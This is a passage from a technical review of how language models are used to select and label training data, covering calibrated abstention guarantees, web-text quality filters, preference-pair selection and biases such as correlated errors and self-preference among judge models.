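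Requiring models to agree can't remove a mistake that they all make. Even their unanimous choices matched people's only 56.1% of the time on the narrower question of which correction better preserved the meaning.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The cut-offs so far were chosen by trial and error. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed how to set a cut-off that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. They call the approach selective evaluation.

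Two obvious measures of a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer and the confidence it states when asked, were both too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the model five times, each time with five examples of one person's past preferences, and average the probabilities from these "simulated annotators". If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to one half and confidence is low. With GPT-4 as the judge on one dataset, this cut the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The gap was 0.113 when the labels in the examples were random, so most of the improvement seems to come from asking several times with varied examples, and little from imitating real people.

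**Calibrating the threshold.** People label about 500 pairs. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many of these pairs the model would judge and how often it would disagree with the human label. From these counts it computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, which the true rate exceeds with probability at most δ. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound rises above the target α. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold that admits 200 pairs passes if there are at most 14 disagreements. That is 7%, well below the target, and the difference allows for luck in the sample. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

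P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the system escalates the pair to a stronger model. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

With Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that order, *Trust or Escalate* reports these averages over 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Dataset | Target agreement | Agreement reached | Coverage |
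|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR | 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% |
| Auto-J (chat responses, with ties) | 80% | 82.1% | 42.6% |

Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs. Where the paper reports a success rate, between 90% and 91% of the splits met the target, as guaranteed. The models are old, but the procedure works with any judge, and a better judge would reach the same agreement at higher coverage.

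The pairs on which the system abstained were harder for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five more human votes per pair on Chatbot Arena pairs. The more popular response received 90.2% of the votes on pairs that the models judged and 81.5% on the rest. With so few votes per pair, random voting would give roughly 70 to 75%, so the difference is larger than it looks. Keeping only high-confidence labels therefore partly selects for pairs with a clear answer, which almost any competent annotator would label well.

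### Later work on the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that later pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and testing on responses from another. The system still met its targets in over 90% of runs, but at a 90% target its coverage fell from 48% to 32%.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They set a target of 85% agreement with people, to be met in 90% of runs. On Anthropic-HH, two sequences of open-weight models met it in only 46.9% and 37.0% of runs. The researchers attribute this to the confidence measure, because agreement did not always rise with confidence. Replacing the measure with a small neural network trained on about 3,000 more labelled examples raised the figures only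 to 51.6% and 42.8%.

Their explanation is probably incomplete. A procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure should keep its guarantee even when confidence is a poor guide to agreement. It should stop early and judge fewer pairs. The way the researchers implemented the test or counted runs may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a developer should check the agreement on a fresh sample rather than rely on the theorem alone.

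A weaker guarantee allows higher coverage. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) controls the expected error rate over all possible calibration samples, but does not guarantee that any particular sample will give a good threshold. At a 10% target, its rule accepts up to 19 errors among 200 calibration pairs, compared with 14 under the earlier rule. *SCOPE* also shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so a judge that favours whichever response comes first ends up with low confidence. On Chatbot Arena, four open-weight judges had error rates just under 10% while judging between 43% and 58% of pairs. Stricter targets reduce coverage, and at 5% the smallest judge covered only about 5% of pairs.

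In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's higher confidence was a much less reliable sign of agreement with people when it picked the best of 20 responses than when it picked the best of five. Their method first cuts the list to a few responses that very probably include the one people prefer, then picks one or abstains. If each step is allowed a 10% error rate, the guaranteed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

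*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases again in a different way instead of abstaining straight away. This gives higher coverage while keeping the error rate under control.

### Sending the rest to people

The uncertain pairs don't have to be thrown away, because they are considerably more useful for people to label than pairs chosen at random. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest judge in the SCOPE study, agreed with the human votes on 81% of the Chatbot Arena pairs overall and on about 90% of the 58% that it accepted, which implies that it agreed on about 68% of the rest. If a person labels one of the rest, the new label will differ from the model's about 32% of the time, compared with 19% for a pair chosen at random.

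Going by the same figures, discarding these pairs seems to gain little. By the rule of thumb, all 100 of this judge's labels are worth about 38 perfect ones, and the 58 confident labels alone are worth about the same. Keeping all 100 but giving the uncertain ones less weight would raise that to about 43.

How many human labels such a system needs depends on the target and the data. With the thresholds from *Trust or Escalate*, people would have to label about a fifth of the pairs in TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, but 57% of those in Auto-J, to reach 80% agreement on the rest. For 90% agreement, they would have to label 44% of the TL;DR pairs and 52% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. Calibration requires additional human labels. RLTHF needed only 6 to 7% of the human effort, but its goal was only to match the results of full human annotation, which doesn't require every remaining label to meet a fixed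 standard. Afzali and colleagues trained the small model on human labels for a random 20 to 30% of the pairs.

Routing by confidence assumes that people are most useful where the model is least sure. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) avoids this assumption by training a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mix of human and model labels, then choosing the mix with the best predicted performance.

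The assumption fails for some pairs, because people may have no settled view of them either. In the grammar study, four people reached a consensus on only 38% of the pairs that the models had disagreed on. One person's vote on such a pair is weak evidence, and paying for it may be worse than dropping the pair. The best pairs for human labelling are hard for the model but clear to people, and they can't be identified from the model's confidence alone.

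### Selector and annotator at equal coverage

A fair test of the two explanations would let both roles leave out the same number of pairs. The example from earlier in which difficulty varies shows what to expect. Workers are right on 95% of 500 easy pairs and 55% of 500 hard ones, the model is right on 90% and 50%, and their errors are independent within each half. Suppose also that the model can tell which pairs are easy, so that it labels all of those before any hard ones:

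| Labels kept | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels on randomly chosen pairs | 680 | 75.0% |
| Original labels that the model agrees with | 680 | 83.1% |
| The model's own labels on its most confident pairs | 680 | 79.4% |
| Original labels on those same confident pairs | 680 | 84.4% |
| Original labels on easy pairs that the model agrees with | 430 | 99.4% |

The selector still does better than the annotator, but by less than four points. Without abstention, the annotator's labels would be 70% accurate, so avoiding hard pairs closes most of the gap. The best of the four sets of 680 was made by using the model only to find easy pairs, without comparing its answers with the workers'. In this example, avoiding hard pairs accounts for at least as much of the selector's gain as checking the labels does.

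If all pairs are equally hard, however, confidence doesn't indicate which labels are correct. Abstention then leaves the annotator's accuracy at 70%, while the selector's labels are 87.5% accurate, as in the original example. Which explanation matters more depends on how much difficulty varies and how well the model's confidence tracks it.

Combining the two kinds of evidence also works well, as the last row shows. If the original labels are right 75% of the time and errors are independent, a matching label triples the odds that the model is right, and a conflicting one divides them by three. If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, a matching label raises that to 87.5%. If it has a 95% chance, a conflicting label lowers that only to 86%. A filter based on agreement alone therefore keeps some doubtful labels and discards pairs on which the model's answer is quite reliable.

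A real experiment would need the first four rows of the table, with the same pairs, the same number of labels in each set, and a sample of trusted labels to measure accuracy. It would also need to train the same model on each set several times, because single runs vary by a few points. Afzali and colleagues ran the third row, at a coverage of 30%, but not the second or the fourth. They compared it with human labels on a much larger set of pairs, so their results can't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of which pairs were chosen.

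The study of logic formulas by Brunello and colleagues comes closer, because its models could reject their own formulas as well as existing ones. The existing formulas they approved were correct more often than the ones they had written and then approved. Both sets had passed the same kind of filter, so abstention alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although the two sets were not matched for size or difficulty.

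## Filtering web text: when agreement with people does not predict useful training data

In most of the cases so far, a label was either right or wrong, and people's judgment was the best available way to check it. The web pages that developers filter for pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word, have no such label. A page is good if models trained on it turn out better, and it isn't obvious that people can tell which pages those are.

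### Human ratings and trained models in DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for comparing ways of choosing pretraining data. Every experiment draws on the same collection of web pages and trains models of fixed sizes with a fixed recipe, so differences in test scores come mainly from the data. The main measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers 100.

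One of the two most relevant filters is fastText, a very simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half, the positive examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5 (a set of instructions with answers) and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the replies. The filter scores each page by the probability that it belongs with the positive examples and keeps the highest-scoring pages.

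The other filter, AskLLM, prompts a language model to answer whether a page is suitable for training, and scores the page by the probability that the model gives to "yes". The best version used Mistral 7B on at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each page. The criteria in its prompt were whether the page was well structured, offered useful facts, taught open-ended tasks such as writing letters or emails, and was free of harmful content.

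The table shows CORE scores for models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| Basic rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
| Pages on the most linked-to websites | 26.1 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

To find out whether people could have predicted this order, 16 AI graduate students and professors rated 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three people rated each page, and the majority vote became its label. Average agreement between raters was 71%, and all three agreed on 281 pages.

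Li and colleagues then compared each filter's scores with these ratings using ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a page people rated good above one they rated bad. Random guessing gives 50%.

AskLLM matched the human ratings best, at about 82%, compared with about 73% for the fastText filters. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31. The ratings did not help in choosing among fastText filters either, since the filters that produced the best and worst models had nearly the same ROC-AUC. Using only the 281 pages that raters agreed on unanimously made little difference, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

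This is good evidence that agreement with people can fail to identify the better filter, but weaker evidence against language models as filters. The comparison includes only one such filter, and its model is very weak by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues also had little chance to measure how much scores vary between training runs.

### Why the closest match to people did worse

AskLLM's high agreement with the human raters probably comes partly from its prompt, which covers much the same points as the raters' instructions. Those instructions were to look for text that would help with tasks such as writing a letter, a poem or an email, and to watch for harmful content. An ROC-AUC of 82% therefore shows that Mistral 7B could apply these criteria roughly as people do, but the criteria may be a poor guide to what a model learns from. A stronger model might follow them more closely without choosing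 better training data.

The ratings are also yes-or-no, so they don't show which good pages are best. The filters in this comparison kept roughly the top 15% of pages. If people call half of all pages good, a filter has to choose among the good ones. It can get a high ROC-AUC just by ranking the obviously bad pages last, even if it chooses poorly among the good ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose pages that are too alike. A page's value depends on what else is in the dataset, so someone who reads pages one at a time can't judge it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

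Their experiments with different positive examples show how far an intuitive idea of quality can mislead. These models had 7 billion parameters, and each fastText filter kept the top 10% of pages:

| Positive examples for fastText | CORE |
|---|---|
| No fastText filter | 38.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (another web collection) | 34.7 |

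A filter that selects pages resembling Wikipedia did worse than no fastText filter, though few people would object to its choices. The successful filter may have an advantage on these particular tests because its positive examples are questions and instructions with answers, and many of the tests consist of questions.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer a more general explanation of how such classifiers work. If a classifier learns perfectly from equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, its score for a page x is

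s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding that page in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, and another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The first is four times as common in the reference set, but the second gets the higher score, 0.91 against 0.67, because it is so much rarer on the web. The filter therefore looks for text that is unlike ordinary web pages as much as for text that is like the reference set.

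Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on data filtered with five different reference sets. For four of the five, accuracy on a test of school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. But the models often became worse at predicting the text of the reference set, and with two of the sets, strict filtering made them worse at this than no filtering. The researchers also found that training on the filtered web pages could beat training on the reference set itself, even when the reference set was large enough for training. They argue that reference sets also contain poor documents, and that the filter gives little weight to those that resemble ordinary web text.

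If this is right, a filter can be useful without recognising good text as people do. It needs to exclude what is common in bad text, and counting words may be enough for that.

### A large model scores a sample and a small one filters the rest

Scoring every page on the web with a large language model would be very expensive, so many developers use one to score only a sample. They then train a small classifier to reproduce those scores and use it to filter the remaining pages. The large model is an annotator because it writes new scores, and the small one is a selector. Because the selector is trained on the annotator's scores, it learns the annotator's mistakes in addition to making its own.

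FineWeb-Edu is a well-known dataset made this way. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how Llama 3 70B scored pages from 0 to 5 for educational value according to written criteria. A classifier with 110 million parameters, which can read at most 512 tokens at a time, then learned to predict these scores. With the usual cut-off of 3, the filter kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

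Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and on their own fastText-filtered dataset. After about 280 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9 on CORE and the fastText one 48.9. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 37.3% and 50.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because the datasets also differ in their source pages and processing. And the two models did about equally well on MMLU when the scoring method compared the probabilities of whole answers instead of the letters A to D.

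Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the FineWeb-Edu classifier responds to style as well as content. They had Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. About 6 to 7% of the pages crossed the cut-off only after rewriting, which is a lot for a filter that keeps about 9% of the text. Two similar classifiers, trained on scores from other language models, had larger average increases.

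Some of these higher scores may be deserved, since other developers rewrite poor pages in this style to make them better training data. But the preference for style is a concern given how badly the Wikipedia-based filter did in DataComp-LM. It also gives people an easy way to slip text into a training set.

The same study asked people to apply the educational criteria to 100 pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap over the whole web could be smaller. A higher cut-off would fix the problem if the model overrated every page equally, but no cut-off can correct for overrating one style, because that changes the ranking.

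Newer projects have mostly kept the small classifier but changed how they choose its examples or judge its results. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a fastText filter whose positive examples include pages that a language model scored highly, instruction data and textbook-style material. Its developers chose these examples because they hypothesized that data which improve a trained model will also train a better filter. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) evaluates filters by training a one-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens from each filter's selection, then comparing average ranks across benchmarks. It also shows that strict filtering can leave too little training data in languages with less text. Keeping only 10% of the Arabic pages meant repeating them ten times.

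### Measuring what a preference pair does to a model

Preference data have the same problem. A pair of responses can have a label that everyone accepts and still be useless for training, for instance because the model already strongly favours the right response.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, estimate each pair's effect directly. The exact effect would require training the model with the pair and again without it, then comparing the two on a validation set. This is impractical for thousands of pairs, so they use an approximation called an influence function:

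influence(d) ≈ ∇L(validation set) · ∇ℓ(d).

The first term is the gradient of the average loss on the validation set, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases this loss fastest. The second term is the gradient of the loss on the single pair d. A small training step on d lowers the validation loss if the product of the two terms is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

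The researchers computed the influence of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback on two small models and divided the pairs into thirds. Further training on the third with the lowest influence made the models worse on separate test pairs. The highest third helped at first, but then the test loss began to rise. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The validation labels are imperfect (in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 wrote them), and the pairs with the highest influence may fit the labels' quirks as well. The test set had only 300 pairs, though the pattern was similar for both models.

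Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a substitute that takes five minutes. It measures how much training on the validation set lowers the model's loss on a pair, and how strongly the model already favours the chosen response. The filter keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures.

They compared it with other filters by training models with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives the win rate on the AlpacaEval questions against the same model before DPO, with a language model as the judge:

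| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% | 67.1% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| 64% selected by the influence substitute | 87.1% | 71.5% | 76.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model, and that a pair which helps one model can harm another. The table gives this some support. GPT-4's selection helped Llama but did nothing for the other two models, and the filter that accounted for the model being trained did best for all three. The pairs this filter selected also overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. However, the researchers tuned the filter's cut-offs, and the main experiments don't include the most direct test, training one model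 on the pairs selected for another.

The value of a preference pair depends only partly on the model being trained. The reward model used no information about that model, but its selection still achieved between 43% and 72% of the influence filter's gain over using all pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected a tenth of their preference pairs with the help of a small Llama model, and the selection worked for other model families too. Compared with training on all the pairs, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.8% to 20.5% for a Mistral model and from 38.2% to 43.8% for a Qwen model. Some pairs are probably bad for almost any model, while the value of others depends on what the model has already learned.

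### Do hard pairs help or harm?

Filters tend to keep easy examples, so it matters whether the hard ones they remove would have been useful. In preference data, a hard pair is usually one with a small margin, meaning the two responses have similar scores. Some researchers argue that these pairs are the most informative because they teach fine distinctions, while others argue that they are mostly noise.

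Deng and colleagues take the second view. In the usual model of preferences, a pair with a true margin of m gets the right label with probability σ(m). That is 55% for a margin of 0.2 and 95% for a margin of 3, so wrong labels are concentrated among pairs with small margins. They show that this noise pulls a reward model's parameters towards zero, and that selecting pairs with large margins counteracts the effect.

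They tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4:

| Pairs used | TL;DR (summaries) | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest margins according to a reward model | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Margins near zero according to a reward model | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Prompt helps predict both responses about equally | 41.3% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
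| Large margins on two measures combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets. But pairs that are hard by another common definition, shown in the fourth row, beat random pairs on two of the three. Selecting pairs by large reward-model margins alone wasn't reliable either, since those pairs did slightly worse than random ones on Anthropic-HH. The combined selection also uses how strongly a small DPO-trained model favours the chosen response, and it was best or close to best on all three datasets.

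The starting model matters too. In a larger experiment with 6,000 pairs, training a basic version of Llama 3 8B on the hard pairs from the fourth row gave a raw win rate of 11.4%, compared with 15.3% for all of UltraFeedback. Training the more capable Instruct version gave 28.0% with the hard pairs and 26.5% with the full dataset. These results fit the idea that a model benefits from fine distinctions only once it has learned the obvious ones, but when the win rate was corrected for length, the hard pairs did slightly worse than the full dataset on the Instruct version.

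He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that moderate margins work best. They had Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 0 to 9, then built pairs with gaps of one point, two or three points, and four or more. Across several benchmarks, training on the moderate pairs beat training on the small-gap pairs by 1.3 points on average and the large-gap pairs by 5.4. Large margins were the worst choice in this study, although they were often the best in Deng's.

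The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure margins on different scales. A one-point gap on a ten-point scale still leaves a fairly clear winner, so such a pair may be easier than one whose responses get nearly equal scores from a reward model. A gap of four or more points usually means that the rejected response is poor, and a competent model learns little from seeing it rejected. He and colleagues also found that response quality mattered more than the gap. Among pairs with similar margins, those whose chosen response scored at least 8 did more than nine points better than those whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

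Much of the dispute comes from using "hard" to describe two kinds of difficulty. A pair can be hard for a judge because neither response is clearly better, or hard for the model in training because it doesn't yet favour the better response. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, point out that the margins used to measure these two kinds of difficulty often give contradictory assessments of the same pair. Their filter selects pairs on which the model's own margin is well below the margin it should have, so the label is probably right and the model still has something to learn. In Zhang's comparison, this method beat training on all pairs for both Llama and Qwen, and roughly matched the influence filter for Qwen.

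Fairly consistent evidence shows that pairs that are hard for a good judge do harm, at least for weaker models. It is less clear how far a developer should favour pairs that are hard for the model, because Deng's filter selects pairs with large margins even when a trained model provides the measure.

### What human agreement can show about a selector

A study by He and colleagues found a close parallel to the DataComp-LM result, with models as annotators. A reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench produced worse training data than a prompted Llama 3.1 70B that scored 84.0. Models trained on Llama's scores did 1.4 points better on average. Detailed scoring guidelines made models and people more consistent in content moderation, but they also did not improve the trained models here.

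Human agreement is the right test of a filter when people define the target, as they do for harmful content or for a reward model that should predict human preferences. Agreement with careful people then measures the target directly, which is why the check on the kept pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2 was sensible. If the goal is a model that does well on other tasks, agreement can show that a filter follows its instructions, but not that those instructions select useful data.

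For that second goal, it is better to train small models on each filter's selection and compare them. In DataComp-LM, the scores of 400-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same datasets, and the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96. Training a 400-million-parameter model took 26 hours on one H100 chip, compared with 3,700 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer can test many filters this way.

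Such tests have their own bias towards filters that select text resembling the benchmarks. When Nait Saada and colleagues used the science test itself as the reference set, their filter gave the best scores on that test, which is weak evidence of how the model would do on other tasks. A benchmark of knowledge and reasoning also won't penalise a filter for letting through private information or abuse. People can spot both when they read the text, so a developer needs human ratings for them even if those ratings don't predict test scores.

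## Models filtering data that related models produced

In several of the datasets described so far, language models wrote the responses, the original labels or both, and another language model then checked them. The check adds little if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a separate set of about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first set, compared with 13% for random choices. In the second set, where every question had three wrong options, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

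*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger overlap. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Similar training may not be the cause, since some of the wrong options would probably tempt people too. If so, switching to a different model would not help much.

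Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the overlap does to a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets about what follows from a short text. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their majority served as the right answer. The models also judged 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

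k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the first dataset, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted majority if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

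On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from pooled votes, so the comparison is rough.

Disagreement among people was moderate or high on two thirds of the items in the first three datasets, so some of the models' "errors" there are defensible minority readings. Such readings can't be the main explanation, though, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

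A correlation of 0.39 would remove much of the advantage of selection. In the earlier example of a 70% accurate model filtering 75% accurate labels, the accuracy of the kept labels would fall from 87.5% to about 80%. With a 90% accurate model, it would fall from 96% to about 91%, barely above the 90% the model would achieve by labelling the data itself.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range among people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other research. The gap may be smaller if people answer the same questions, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

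The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. These models are now old, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

### Judges that favour related models

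A language model judging without an answer key tends to mark an answer as correct if it would have given the same one, so it can appear to favour models that share its mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. After controlling for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

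Judge models also favour responses from their own family when there is no single right answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare responses from models in the same four families, excluding each judge's own. They then compared how often each family's responses won under judges from that family and under other judges. Qwen responses, for example, won 62.0% of comparisons under Qwen judges and 54.4% under judges from other families. Across the four families, the win rate averaged 6.7 percentage points higher with same-family judges, and the difference persisted after controls for length, style and human preferences.

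Judging each pair in both orders, the usual precaution, doesn't remove this preference. The verdict changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, which Awuni and colleagues counted as ties. On the remaining pairs, which are the ones a filter would keep if it required consistent verdicts, the advantage for relatives was 21.1 points. Part of the increase over the average for all pairs is arithmetic, since the ties had diluted that average, and the remaining pairs also came more often from some judges than others.

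Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Text from the judges' own family was more predictable to them, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. The adjustment doesn't prove that predictability is the cause, because good text may also be more predictable to a judge.

Much of what earlier studies called self-preference is probably a failure to recognise wrong answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) had judge models compare their own answers with better ones from another model. They then replaced each judge's answer with a similarly poor one from a third model. The judges often chose the third model's answer too, and this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder was larger for some of the bigger models. On one test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong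 answer 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer.

Choosing a judge from a different family should reduce the preference for related models, but most of the wrong approvals in this study came from questions that were too hard for the judge. To catch those errors, a developer would need a more capable judge or one that is given the correct answer.

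Hiding the author's name is not enough to stop a model from favouring its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind evaluation when judges rated selections instead of written text. This is consistent with the idea that judges favour their own text because its wording is familiar. Chae and colleagues also found that labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it, so a filter's prompt should leave out any such label.

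### A vision-language judge trained on its own verdicts

If related models share mistakes and preferences, a model that learns from its own judgments should mostly reinforce them. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, nevertheless got some improvement this way. They used Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which accepts images as well as text, to write the responses, judge them and supply the training data for the next judge. Each round has three steps:

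1. The model writes pairs of responses to questions about images. For long answers such as captions, it writes two responses and puts deliberate errors into one, for example by changing a colour or a number. For short answers, it answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the better response if it appeared at least five times, and a random different answer becomes the worse one.
2. The current judge compares each pair in both orders and explains its verdicts. The filter keeps them only if the judge picked the intended response both times.
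3. The kept verdicts and explanations train the next version of the judge.

After four rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. GPT-4o scored 62.4% and 71.3%. Both benchmarks consist of pairs, so guessing would score about 50% unless the scoring requires a correct verdict in both orders. The final judge is much better than the first on VL-RewardBench, but it is still not very good on either benchmark.

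Much of the gain may come from the model losing a bias towards one position. The share of data that passed the filter rose from 19% in the first round to 43% by the fourth. A judge that guessed independently in each order would pass 25% of the time, and one that always picked the first response would never pass. The original model's 19% is worse than guessing, which suggests a strong position bias, and training on data that passes the two-order filter counters that bias.

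The loop can also teach the judge something about quality, because the intended ranking sometimes comes from how the data was made rather than from a judgment. When the model puts errors into a caption, the pipeline records which caption it changed and ranks that one lower. This ranking doesn't depend on whether the judge can find the errors, so it shares none of the judge's mistakes. It is wrong only if the change did no harm or the unaltered caption was already worse. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon pipeline that changed product descriptions to fit a label chosen in advance, and estimates that about 9.5% of the labels were still wrong.

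A majority vote provides less independent information, since all 16 answers come from the same model. Voting removes occasional errors, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently becomes the "better" response, and the judge will probably approve it.

Lin and colleagues compared a judge trained on short-answer pairs built from majority votes with one trained on pairs built from the correct answers supplied with the dataset. The majority-vote judge did better, by 8.6% on the reasoning part of one benchmark and 9.5% on questions about images in the other, although one would expect known correct answers to work better.

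The majority-vote set's advantage seems to come mostly from its size. The judge agreed with more of its pairs, so more passed the filter. When the researchers cut the set to the same size as the other, its advantage shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason, which training then reinforces. The requirement of five matching answers may also have removed questions that were too hard for the judge to reason about. But the remaining gap could easily be due to chance, because the overall score on VL-RewardBench fell by 3.3 points between the second and third rounds and rose by 5 in the next.

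The comparison shows that a weak judge may learn more from many questions within its ability than from fewer correct labels, some of which it matched by luck. It doesn't show that a model's consensus is more accurate than an answer key.

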